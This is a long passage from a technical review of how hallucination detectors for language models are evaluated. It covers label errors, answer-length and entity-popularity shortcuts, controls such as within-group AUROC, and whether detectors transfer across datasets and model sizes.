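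Perplexity's 0.852 is odd for another reason. The paper reports that Mistral's perplexity tends to be lower for longer replies (correlation −0.42). ROUGE-L labels long replies "hallucinated", so a detector that treats high perplexity as suspicious should have done badly. Yet no AUROC in the paper's tables is below 0.5. A likely explanation is that the researchers reversed a detector's scores whenever that gave a better result. If so, the 0.852 means that low perplexity predicted the "hallucinated" label, the opposite of what the method assumes. Deciding before the test whether high or low scores count as suspicious would avoid this problem.

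Putting five example answers in the prompt brought the two sets of labels closer together, presumably because the replies became shorter. On NQ-Open, the gap between a detector's scores under the two sets of labels fell from 19 points to 8 for effective rank with Llama, and from 27 to 17 for perplexity with Mistral.

The examples also increased the number of NQ-Open questions Llama refused to answer from 139 to 692. The study counts refusals as hallucinated, and with examples they make up about 27% of Llama's "hallucinated" answers under the judge. The AUROC in that setting therefore partly measures how a detector responds to refusals.

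Replacing ROUGE-L with another automatic measure would not have solved the problem. The researchers tried four others, including BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words. When the prompt contained no examples, ROUGE-L was better than all four at separating the answers the judge labeled correct from those it labeled hallucinated.

### Answer length as a detector

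Reply length is the most obvious link between ROUGE-L's errors and the detectors' scores. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and effective rank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Effective rank depends on length partly for a mathematical reason, because it estimates how many independent directions a reply's hidden states cover, and five tokens cannot cover more than five directions. The researchers had adapted effective rank as a new hallucination detector, and it looked promising before they changed the labels but not after.

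In a further test, they repeated sentences within Mistral's replies, which adds no new claims. The AUROC under ROUGE-L labels rose each time:

| Dataset | Original replies | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The paper doesn't name the detector. It may be perplexity, whose scores on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match the starting values, but perplexity scored only 0.516 on SQuAD in the main results. The experiment still shows that a detector's AUROC can rise by up to 11 points without the detector getting any better at finding false statements.

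Reply length helps detect hallucinations under the judge's labels too, so its signal is not only an artefact of ROUGE-L. With examples in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's ten replies had an AUROC of 0.713 over the three datasets. Only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. The researchers suggest that wrong replies are longer because a model adds context to make a wrong answer coherent, and because one mistake leads to others. Valjakka and colleagues found that a judge can be less reliable on long replies, so some of this signal could still come from errors in the labels.

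Santilli and colleagues found reply length less useful. They tested eight detection methods on four datasets and four models, and changed only the labelling method. Length did about as well as established detectors when the labels came from word overlap or similar automatic measures, but it ranked last when a judge supplied the labels. The two studies used different prompts and compared length with different methods, which for Santilli and colleagues included trained probes, so both results could be right. Reporting the AUROC of reply length next to that of a new detector takes almost no extra work and would show readers how much the detector adds.

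Asking for short answers or fixing the length, as Goldshtein and colleagues did for the open models, reduces the problem. But a detector with access to token identities could in principle find where the model would have stopped and work out how long the real answer was.

### When judges grade other judges

A judge's labels depend less on length, but they can favour detectors that resemble the judge. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, using answers that models wrote from supplied passages, where "hallucination" means a departure from the passage. People had labelled all the test answers. The researchers replaced these labels first with a language model's verdicts, then with the human labels after flipping 15% of them at random.

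They measured performance with a different F1 from the word-overlap score used for labelling. It combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags:

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Judge with examples | Judge with improved prompt | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.675 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Language model | 0.763 | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |
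| Human, 15% flipped | 0.611 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |

(SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between an answer and further samples.)

All four detectors seemed to improve when scored against the language model's labels, though only 74.9% of those labels matched the human ones. The two detectors that were judges gained the most, about 24 points each. They were apparently variants of the judge that had supplied the labels, so they shared many of its mistakes. Randomly flipping labels lowered every score, as one would expect from the AUROC formula, and left the detectors with nearly equal scores.

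The same could happen on PopQA or HotpotQA if a study uses one model both to label the answers and to detect hallucinations. The two tasks would differ more than they did here, because the model would have the gold answer when labelling but not when detecting. But it could still accept the same false detail in both tasks, such as a wrong date it learned in training.

### Training on wrong labels

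Detectors trained on labels can also learn from the wrong ones. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) shows that, if the errors are random, a detector can still be trained for the best AUROC without knowing how many labels are wrong. This fits the formula above, in which random errors move every detector's score towards 0.5 but leave the best detector ranked first.

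In practice, the result depends on the *loss*, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let *z* be positive when the detector's output matches the label and negative when it does not. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that random errors leave the best detector unchanged if the loss ℓ is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(*z*) + ℓ(−*z*) is the same for every *z*. In their experiments, symmetric losses did significantly better than many common alternatives when labels were wrong. The usual loss for probes, ln(1 + e^(−*z*)), is not symmetric. Its penalty for a mismatch keeps growing with the detector's confidence, from 0.69 at *z* = 0 to 3.05 at −3 and 6.00 at −6, so a few wrong labels on clear-cut answers can have a large effect on the weights.

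Wrong labels lowered scores only modestly in Chen and colleagues' tests. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on four sets of wrong labels: one from a language model, two based on annotators who had disagreed with the majority, and one with random flips. The model's F1 on human test labels was 0.663 after training on clean labels and between 0.631 and 0.643 after training on the others. They claim in the introduction that errors concentrated on difficult answers do more harm than random ones, but these results show no clear difference.

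Systematic errors are harder to notice when the same rule labels both the training and the test answers. A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels can learn to recognise long replies and score well on the test for doing so. Santilli and colleagues trained one kind of probe on two sets of labels, one from a judge and one from a version of ROUGE-L that ignores the reply's length. Probes were among the methods whose standing changed most when they changed the test labels.

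### Which rankings survive a change of labels

In *The Illusion of Progress*, when results are averaged over the three datasets and the prompt contains no examples, reply length ranks first for both Llama and Mistral under ROUGE-L labels, while semantic entropy ranks first for both under the judge's labels. With examples, semantic entropy still ranks first under the judge for Mistral but is second to perplexity for Llama. It is the only detector that does consistently well under the judge's labels. LogDet does poorly under both sets of labels, at least without examples. The order of the other detectors depends heavily on the labels. Perplexity's rank also depends on the model. Without examples, it is second under the judge for Llama and seventh for Mistral.

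Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers and compared these labels with those from seven automatic methods. The three methods that agreed best with people were a prompted judge, a language model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, and the version of ROUGE-L that ignores length, with a threshold that requires the whole gold answer. Rankings of detectors were fairly stable across these three. A ranking is therefore more trustworthy if it holds under two reasonably accurate labelling methods that work differently than if it depends on a single rule.

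GURI's lead over LOS-Net has not been tested this way. It held for all three open models on all three datasets, but every label came from the containment rule. The gains were smallest on TriviaQA, at 2 to 4 points, where the rule accepted alternative names. They were 6 to 10 points on HotpotQA and 8 to 12 on Natural Questions, which both had a single gold answer per question. With GPT-4.1, GURI gained 6 points on HotpotQA and lost slightly on TriviaQA.

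This pattern would appear if GURI had partly learned the labelling rule's mistakes. For example, containment accepts almost any long reply when the gold answer is "no". GURI receives the candidate tokens, so it could learn that questions with "Yes" and "No" among them usually get the label "factual", while LOS-Net receives only the probabilities. Other explanations are possible, because the datasets also differ in difficulty and the Natural Questions prompts included a passage. Relabelling the stored test replies with a judge would help to separate these explanations without rerunning the language models or the detectors.

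## Entity popularity and other shortcuts that predict which answers are wrong

A test of a hallucination detector can mislead even when every label is correct. Models make most of their mistakes on obscure subjects and certain kinds of question, so a detector can rank answers well by recognising what the question is about, without examining the answer. "Popularity bias" can mean this shortcut, that the hallucination rate depends on a dataset's mix of famous and obscure subjects, or that labels are less reliable for obscure subjects. The evidence is good for the shortcut, strong for the effect of the mix and thin for the difference in label reliability.

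### The mix of famous and obscure subjects

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, turned 12,293 Wikidata facts into sentences for a model to complete, and sorted the subjects into three bands by their Wikipedia page views. LLaMA-3-8B gave the right answer 52% of the time in the most popular band and 5% of the time in the least popular one. A researcher who tested it on a mix of those two bands would get very different hallucination rates depending on the mix:

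| Share of questions about popular subjects | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 57% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 20% | 86% |

A hallucination rate measured on PopQA depends on which subjects the dataset includes as well as on the model, so two models' rates are comparable only if both models answer the same questions.

The link between popularity and model accuracy is evidently not due to questions about obscure facts being more confusing in themselves. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. On Natural Questions, people given the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest such documents, the opposite of the pattern for models.

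The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text, then deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of selected TriviaQA questions and trained a new model on the rest. The deletions removed about 30% of C4. The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had only a few. This is good evidence that repetition in the training text causes models to remember facts, although the experiment did not directly test the effect of page views.

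Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that models still fail on rarely mentioned facts even as they get larger.

### How a detector can score well without reading the answer

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions about athletes' sports and 1,000 about the authors of books. A model answers 80% of the sport questions and 20% of the author questions correctly. A "detector" gives every author question a suspicion score of 1 and every sport question a score of 0. There are 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 correct answers, which make a million pairs:

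| Hallucinated answer | Correct answer | Number of pairs | Points for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author question | Sport question | 800 × 800 = 640,000 | 1 |
| Author question | Author question | 800 × 200 = 160,000 | ½ |
| Sport question | Sport question | 200 × 800 = 160,000 | ½ |
| Sport question | Author question | 200 × 200 = 40,000 | 0 |

The total is 800,000 points, so the AUROC is 0.80. Within each relation, however, every answer has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score therefore doesn't help identify the 200 correct answers among the author questions.

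Page views can work in the same way. Cheang and colleagues tested them as a detector on two kinds of wrong answer. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it has probably used a real association between Obama and Chicago that doesn't answer the question, which the researchers call an *associated hallucination*. If it gives Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, it may have no information about her, which makes the answer an *unassociated hallucination*.

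To separate the two, they blocked the model's later computation from using the words that name the subject, and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. They then tested page views, the probability of the answer and three kinds of probe, each on 200 correct answers and 200 errors, and repeated this with five random splits of the data. The average AUROCs were:

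| Evidence | LLaMA, associated errors | LLaMA, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

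For unassociated errors, page views alone come within six points of the best probe on LLaMA and eight points on Mistral. Anyone can look up page views without running the model. Unassociated errors are the more common kind, making up 84% of LLaMA's mistakes. Averaging the page-view AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by the number of errors of each kind, gives about 0.81 for all of LLaMA's errors and 0.79 for Mistral's.

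Page views do not separate associated errors from correct answers because both mostly concern famous subjects. Cheang and colleagues argue that associated errors may be a large share of the hallucinations people meet in practice, since people mostly ask about popular subjects. However, even in the most popular band, 34% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors, compared with 14% that were associated errors.

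Part of the contrast follows from how the researchers formed the groups. They defined unassociated errors by weak dependence on the subject, and models depend less on subjects that rarely appeared in training. Popularity cannot explain the last-token probe's score of 0.69 on LLaMA's associated errors, but the test sets mix different relations, and a probe could get some of that score by detecting relations that the model often gets wrong.

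### Predicting errors from the question alone

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* measures how well a detector can perform using only the question. The researchers fed each question to sBERT, a small model (22.7 million parameters) that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They trained a classifier to predict from those numbers alone whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. For comparison, they trained a probe on LLaMA's hidden state at the point where its answer begins.

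They ran both again after removing some of the shortcuts. For HotpotQA, they dropped the comparison questions. For ParaRel, a set of facts from 31 domains written as prompts, they tested on domains that had not appeared in training. For Mintaka, a set of questions from crowd workers, they dropped yes/no and numerical questions and tested on new subject areas. The AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Question only, original | Question only, controlled | Probe, original | Probe, controlled |
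|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

(The paper also gives 0.70 for the question-only classifier on the original HotpotQA questions.)

The researchers did not test PopQA. Of the datasets they did test, ParaRel is the most similar to it, because both turn stored facts into questions or prompts with fixed wording. The probe scores 0.89 on ParaRel, but a classifier with no access to the model scores 0.83, and the probe's score falls to 0.70 on new domains. A PopQA study that trains and tests a probe on all 16 relations could have the same weakness.

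A simpler score generalized better. The researchers told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this average had an AUROC of 0.69 in the original test and 0.73 on new domains, where it beat the probe. A single confidence score can contain little information about a question's topic, which may be why it depends less on the choice of questions.

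The study estimates the model's own contribution by subtracting the question-only AUROC from the probe's. For HotpotQA, the difference is 12 points, or 18 after the comparison questions are removed. This is only a rough guide, because AUROCs from different kinds of evidence are not additive and a probe has less room to improve on a baseline of 0.83 than on one of 0.55.

Bad labels can also inflate the question-only classifier's score. If many correct answers are labeled as hallucinations because the gold answers omit co-producers, a classifier that flags every producer question will appear to find hallucinations. Its score would fall if someone completed the gold answers.

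### HotpotQA's shortcuts

Popularity probably matters less in HotpotQA than in PopQA, because Yang and colleagues chose its bridge entities from lists of popular pages. The article that links to the bridge entity could still be about almost any subject, including an obscure one.

The question about the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, for example, names a college basketball tournament, and its bridge entity is Buddy Hield, a professional player. The tournament's page views would make the question look obscure, while Hield's would make it look much easier. A model needs to know a fact about each to answer, so neither page-view count is enough to measure the question's difficulty.

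Question type is a bigger shortcut, because a model can guess many of the comparison questions correctly but almost none of the bridge questions. In the awareness study, a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 33.8% of all HotpotQA questions correctly, and 26.6% of those that weren't comparison questions. If comparisons were 21% of the test, as Jiang and Bansal found for the development set, the model must have answered about 61% of them correctly.

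These figures are enough to work out what a detector would score if it flagged every bridge question and no comparison question. About 88% of the wrong answers are to bridge questions, as are 62% of the correct ones. With only two possible scores, the AUROC is halfway between 0.5 and 0.5 plus the difference between those shares, which can be written as

AUROC = 0.5 + ½ × (0.88 − 0.62) = 0.63.

The question-only classifier reached 0.64 for this model, but only 0.55 without comparison questions, so most of what it had learned about HotpotQA was how to tell comparison questions from bridge questions. Researchers can easily remove this shortcut because the dataset labels each question's type.

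### Whether labels are worse for obscure subjects

Gold answers are plausibly less reliable for obscure subjects, since fewer volunteers check those Wikidata entries, but direct evidence is harder to find. Kandpal and colleagues' results for human annotators suggest the opposite. The researchers measured accuracy by whether one annotator's answer agreed with those of four others, and agreement was highest for the rarest facts. Their proposed explanation is that questions about rare facts tend to be simpler and the Wikipedia pages shorter. But those annotators were reading a page that contained the answer, which does not test whether a database entry is complete.

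*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) provides some indirect evidence about judges. It tested whether models could identify incorrect statements, such as a false inference about where an organisation has offices. GPT-4 did 21% worse on statements to which language models assign low probability than on more familiar ones, and the gap was larger for the other models tested. Comparing a reply with a gold answer is a different task, and Lee and colleagues found that judges can usually do it even for questions they would have answered wrongly themselves.

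Lee and colleagues also found that judges ignored a false gold answer more often when it named a very famous person. If this also holds for the dataset's own mistakes, a judge will correct some of those about famous people and copy most of those about obscure ones. The labels would then be less accurate for obscure subjects even if the gold answers were equally accurate for both.

If the labelling rule wrongly marks correct answers as hallucinated more often for obscure subjects, the popularity shortcut would look better than it is, because a detector that flags obscure subjects would be credited for flagging those correct answers. Researchers could test for this by checking equal samples of labels for popular and unpopular subjects, but the samples would need to be large. With 200 labels from each group and error rates of 5% and 10%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run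 from about zero to ten percentage points.

### Signals for known and unknown entities

A model's hidden states seem to encode whether it has information about a subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

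They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few components chosen from a large set. Many of these components are active only for a recognisable kind of text. For each component, the researchers calculated

separation = (share of unknown entities for which it is active) − (share of known entities for which it is active),

and, for the opposite signal, the same with the two shares exchanged. They chose the components with the highest worst-case separation across players, films, cities and songs, so that a component that worked only for films would lose. One of the chosen components is active for "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan", and for a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" but not for "Yellow Submarine".

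The components also affect behaviour. The chat version of the smaller model refused to answer some of 100 questions about unknown entities. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component, the model refused nearly all of them, and when they removed the model's ability to write to that component, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening it could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known player. These interventions were large, about twice the size of the hidden state, so they show that the component can control refusals but not how much it does so in ordinary use.

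A model can recognise an entity and still answer wrongly, so Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for components that differed between right and wrong answers. They read the hidden state just before the answer and left out refusals. The best component had an AUROC of 0.73 in an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters. This figure covers only films, cities and songs, because the model refused almost every question about players. In ordinary web text, the component is active in passages about undisclosed or uncertain things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

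Discarding partly known entities made the recognition test easier than real use. When a model can name a film's director but not its composer, for example, a signal about the film as a whole will mispredict whether one of the two answers is correct.

### Self-knowledge or shortcut

A signal that depends on the subject can still be useful. If a model has little information about Brenda Johnston, for example, it helps to have a warning about any answer it gives about her. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, consider it essential for models to recognise the limits of their knowledge. They report that the 20 models they tested can do this to some extent, but less well than people.

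*When Not to Trust Language Models*, by Mallen and colleagues, shows that even a signal as crude as page views can help decide when to give GPT-3 extra text. The method needs no information from inside the model. Mallen and colleagues set a popularity threshold for each relation, supplied text only for subjects below it, and tested the thresholds on questions they had not used to choose them. The best combination answered 46.5% of PopQA questions correctly, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. The approach could also halve the cost of using GPT-3.

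That last point is the main objection to many detectors. Predicting errors from the question is useful, but a paper that claims to read a model's self-knowledge from its hidden states should predict them better than a lookup of page views does. The awareness study makes a related criticism of the dataset from Yin and colleagues. One of the dataset's "unanswerable" questions is "Do you like to go to the mountains?", which has that label regardless of what a model has learned, so a program could sort such questions from their text alone.

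A model's self-knowledge should depend on what that model has learned. One way to test whether a detector measures this is to use its scores for one model to predict another model's errors. If the scores predict both models' errors equally well, they mostly reflect properties of the questions. The informative questions are the ones only one of the two models gets right. Darshan and colleagues found that correctness labels differed between models on about one question in ten, so their 600 questions would supply only about 60 of these.

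Ferrando and colleagues also tested the models on 283 songs released after their training data ended. The "unknown" component was active more often for these songs, and the "known" component less often. A new hit can have many page views yet be absent from the training text, so this result supports the view that the signal reflects the model's own information rather than general fame.

A signal that predicts wrong answers could still reflect only whether a name is familiar. To show that it concerns a specific fact, researchers need several questions about the same subject, some of which the model answers correctly. For example, PopQA can include questions about a film's director, screenwriter, producer and composer. A familiarity signal would be the same for all four questions, whereas a signal about the fact should be stronger for those the model gets wrong.

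Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those with unassociated errors, 28% of those with associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly before the training. The last two rates are nearly equal, so the training had taught the model to refuse questions about unfamiliar subjects but not to separate true answers from false ones about familiar subjects.

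### Controls for shortcuts

The easiest control is a question-only baseline. Researchers train a small classifier on the text of the questions, with the same labels and train/test split as the detector, and report both AUROCs. A text classifier like sBERT has little information about which names are famous, so for PopQA the baseline should also receive the relation and the logarithm of the subject's page views. Adding the detector's score to this baseline and measuring the improvement is better than subtracting one AUROC from the other, because it shows directly whether the detector adds information that the baseline lacks.

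Next, researchers can calculate AUROC within one relation and popularity band at a time. If group *g* has *m*_g hallucinated answers, *n*_g correct ones and an AUROC of *A*_g, the combined figure is

within-group AUROC = Σ *m*_g *n*_g *A*_g / Σ *m*_g *n*_g.

This counts only pairs in which both answers come from the same group. For the sport and author questions above, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.80. With 16 relations and five bands, PopQA has 80 groups, averaging 178 questions each. Some would be much smaller, since colour has only 34 questions across all five bands, but the weights give small groups little influence.

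The popularity bands must be narrow enough that page views barely predict which answers are wrong within a band. Researchers can check this by using page views as the detector within each band. If the AUROC is well above 0.5, popularity still varies too much inside the bands.

This control can be too strict. A model gets obscure subjects wrong partly because it lacks information about them, and matching on popularity removes that part of the signal along with the shortcut. A paper should therefore report both the ordinary AUROC, which measures how useful a detector is on the full mix of questions, and the within-group figure, which shows how much of the detector's success does not depend on recognising the relation or the subject's popularity.

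Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes any signal a detector could get from the question alone. Researchers sample several replies to each question, keep the questions with at least one right and one wrong reply, and count how often the wrong reply gets the higher suspicion score. A detector that uses only the hidden state before the answer begins gives both replies the same score, so its AUROC here is exactly 0.5. A disagreement score also has an AUROC of 0.5, because it assigns one value to the whole set of replies. Neither method can distinguish the right reply from the wrong one, but both can still help decide which questions need a search.

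Few questions qualify for this test. In the experiments by Simhi and colleagues, only about 5% of TriviaQA questions had both right and wrong replies. At that rate, all of PopQA would yield about 700 questions. A higher temperature would produce more, but the test would still leave out errors that the model repeats every time. The two answers can also differ in fame. If the model's wrong guess is usually a better-known director than the right answer, a detector could succeed by flagging famous names, so researchers should compare the page views of the two answers as well.

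A trained detector needs a test set that shares no entities with its training set. If *The Faculty* appears in training with a question about its director and in testing with one about its producer, a probe can learn that the model often answers questions about that film incorrectly. For PopQA, Wikidata IDs make it easy to keep all questions about a subject in the same split. HotpotQA is harder to split because each question involves two articles, so shared articles can link questions in a chain through much of the dataset. It is simpler to choose the test questions first and then delete any training question that uses one of their articles.

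Even when the training and test sets share no entities, a probe can still use the popularity shortcut by learning a general sign of familiarity from one set of names and applying it to the other. Differences between relations also remain, but researchers can address them by leaving whole relations out of training, as the awareness study did with ParaRel's domains.

### Measuring popularity

These controls depend on a measure of popularity, and the usual ones count different things:

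| Measure | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | A free lookup | Reflects what people read, and changes with the news |
| Links to the subject's Wikipedia page | A copy of Wikipedia | Reflects only what Wikipedia's editors write |
| Training documents that mention the subject | The training text and software to identify entities in it | Misses whether the documents mention the fact |
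| Training documents that mention the subject and the answer | The same, and the gold answer | A detector cannot use it |

Link counts should be steadier than page views, since a news story rarely adds many links. A link also shows that somebody wrote about the subject, which is closer to what a model learns from. But an article can have many links because it is in a standard list or navigation box, and most training text comes from outside Wikipedia.

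Counting entity mentions in the training text is the most direct method, but it requires the most computation. Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores to identify the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. The results were still imperfect. Of the 300 documents they checked that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a TriviaQA question, 33% contained enough information to answer it, and another 27% contained something relevant.

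Counting the documents that mention both the subject and the answer is useful for rare facts. Over all questions, the number of documents that mentioned the subject and the number that mentioned the answer each predicted accuracy too. Neither did among questions for which fewer than five documents mentioned both. Page views have the same limitation, so they may be least informative for the obscure facts that researchers most want to study.

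Most companies do not publish their training text, but a public collection may be an adequate substitute. Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections and got very similar rankings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. But TriviaQA mostly asks about facts that appear in hundreds or thousands of documents. The agreement could be weaker for PopQA's rarest subjects, where one extra web page can double the count.

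For PopQA, page views are a sensible default because they come with the dataset and a detector's baseline can use them. Where a model's training text is public, researchers can also regroup the questions by how often the subject and answer appear together in that text, and see whether the within-group AUROC changes. They can use the gold answer for this because the count only groups questions for evaluation and is never given to the detector. HotpotQA needs a rule for questions with more than one entity. When Mallen and colleagues compared PopQA with Natural Questions, they used the least popular entity in each Natural Questions item. The same rule would suit HotpotQA if it also covered the bridge entity, which the question usually doesn't name but researchers can find from the source paragraphs.

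## How far results from these datasets carry over

Researchers who test a detector on PopQA or HotpotQA usually hope it will also work on other questions, stronger models, longer answers and models that can search the web. The evidence that detectors transfer is strongest for other closed-book questions that ask for the same kind of fact, but detectors usually lose some accuracy even on those.

### From one dataset to another

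Goldshtein and colleagues trained GURI on HotpotQA answers and tested it on TriviaQA answers, then did the reverse, with no further training on the new dataset. All the answers were closed-book. They also tried each trained detector on the other models' answers. Over their three open models, the average AUROCs were:

| Tested on | Confidence score | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same dataset | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
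| Same model, other dataset | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Other model, same dataset | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Other model, other dataset | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The confidence score is a simple summary of the token probabilities, so it does not depend on what the other two detectors were trained on. GURI keeps most of its advantage over guessing when only the dataset changes, but it does no better than the confidence score when the model changes too. Some of what carries over could also reflect labelling mistakes, since the researchers labelled both datasets by containment.

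Orgad, Toker and colleagues found a similar limit for probes in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They trained probes on ten datasets, including HotpotQA, arithmetic problems and film reviews, and tested each probe on the other datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, but none could fall below it because they recorded the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. A probe with an AUROC of 0.35 on a new dataset would get 0.65, even though it tends to rate correct answers there as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones.

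Orgad and colleagues' more informative test compared their probes with a simpler method, which uses the lowest score the model gave to any token in its answer. On a new dataset, the probes rarely did better. The exceptions were groups of datasets that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles. PopQA was not tested, but it probably belongs with these three because it asks for the same kind of recall and most of its questions are about films, books and music.

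A change of subject alone can make a detector much less accurate. Yao and colleagues trained detectors on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions, then tested them on BioASQ, which has biomedical questions. Probes that used only the answer's hidden state did much worse there. The version of QAOD that did best on BioASQ used only *v*, the part of the answer's hidden state that remains after removing its component along the question's hidden state. It beat the strongest answer-only probe by more than 10 points on all four models. On familiar datasets, the best version also included the question's hidden state. This fits the idea that information about the question helps a detector mainly by showing which topics the model gets wrong, since those topics change with the dataset.

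The weakest results come from studies in which models write from supplied text. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues tested five detectors on RAGTruth, a set of human-labelled summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data. With Llama 2 7B, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.80 on RAGTruth, but 0.48 to 0.55 when moved to SQuAD. A rule that flagged every description of structured data and nothing else scored 0.71 on RAGTruth. HotpotQA's comparison questions allow the same kind of shortcut, although the result does not directly apply to closed-book answers because "hallucination" here means a departure from the supplied text.

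Newer detectors offer the best counterevidence to these findings. *TriLens* (2026), which measures a model's uncertainty at each layer, has an average AUROC of 0.907 when the training and test questions come from the same dataset and 0.848 when they come from different ones. Two older probes fell from 0.825 to 0.738 and from 0.778 to 0.678 in the same test. TriLens scored above 0.79 on all 12 transfers, though TriviaQA was the least useful of its four training sets. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports less consistent results for a detector transferred from TriviaQA to DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset. The AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.71 for Qwen, and the reported average implies about 0.61 for Llama.

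A high score on a new dataset can also mean that the dataset is easy. The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026), trained on RAGTruth, scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, better than on RAGTruth itself for three of the four models that supplied the hidden states. But HaluEval's false answers, which ChatGPT was prompted to write, are easy to recognise by their length. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector that had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66–69% on datasets of natural errors. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues similarly found in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) that earlier claims that hidden states encode truth held up only in part on more realistic data, and that detectors still had trouble with answers that models had written themselves.

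### From small models to current ones

Most of the detector studies described so far use open models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters, because researchers can run them cheaply and inspect their hidden states. A probe trained on one model usually doesn't work on another. *CHORD* describes a test of three kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. Each probe worked well on its own model but performed close to chance on the other two. The three models' hidden states contain the same number of values, but each model uses those values differently, so a probe weight that suits the 500th value in one model has no particular meaning in another.

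Obeso, Arditi and colleagues had much better results in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) because they ran one model's answers through a second model and applied the second model's probe, rather than moving a probe between models. The probe's AUROC on these answers was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. This method also works on text from closed models, whose hidden states are not public. However, every probe did worse on text from larger models. The researchers suggest that a small model may lack the facts it would need to recognise a larger model's correct answers.

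The size of the model can also change which detector is best. Obeso and colleagues tested the same methods on two sizes of Llama, using TriviaQA and LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long, detailed answers:

| Detector | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B | LongFact, 8B | LongFact, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Token entropy | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
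| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Probe with a fine-tuned model | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

On TriviaQA, token entropy (the model's uncertainty about its next token) beats the linear probe for the 8B model but loses to it by about 10 points for the 70B model. Testing only the 8B model would have led to recommending the wrong method for the 70B model. The probes had an advantage at both sizes because their training data included labelled TriviaQA answers. With only two models tested, it is unclear whether the pattern continues at larger sizes.

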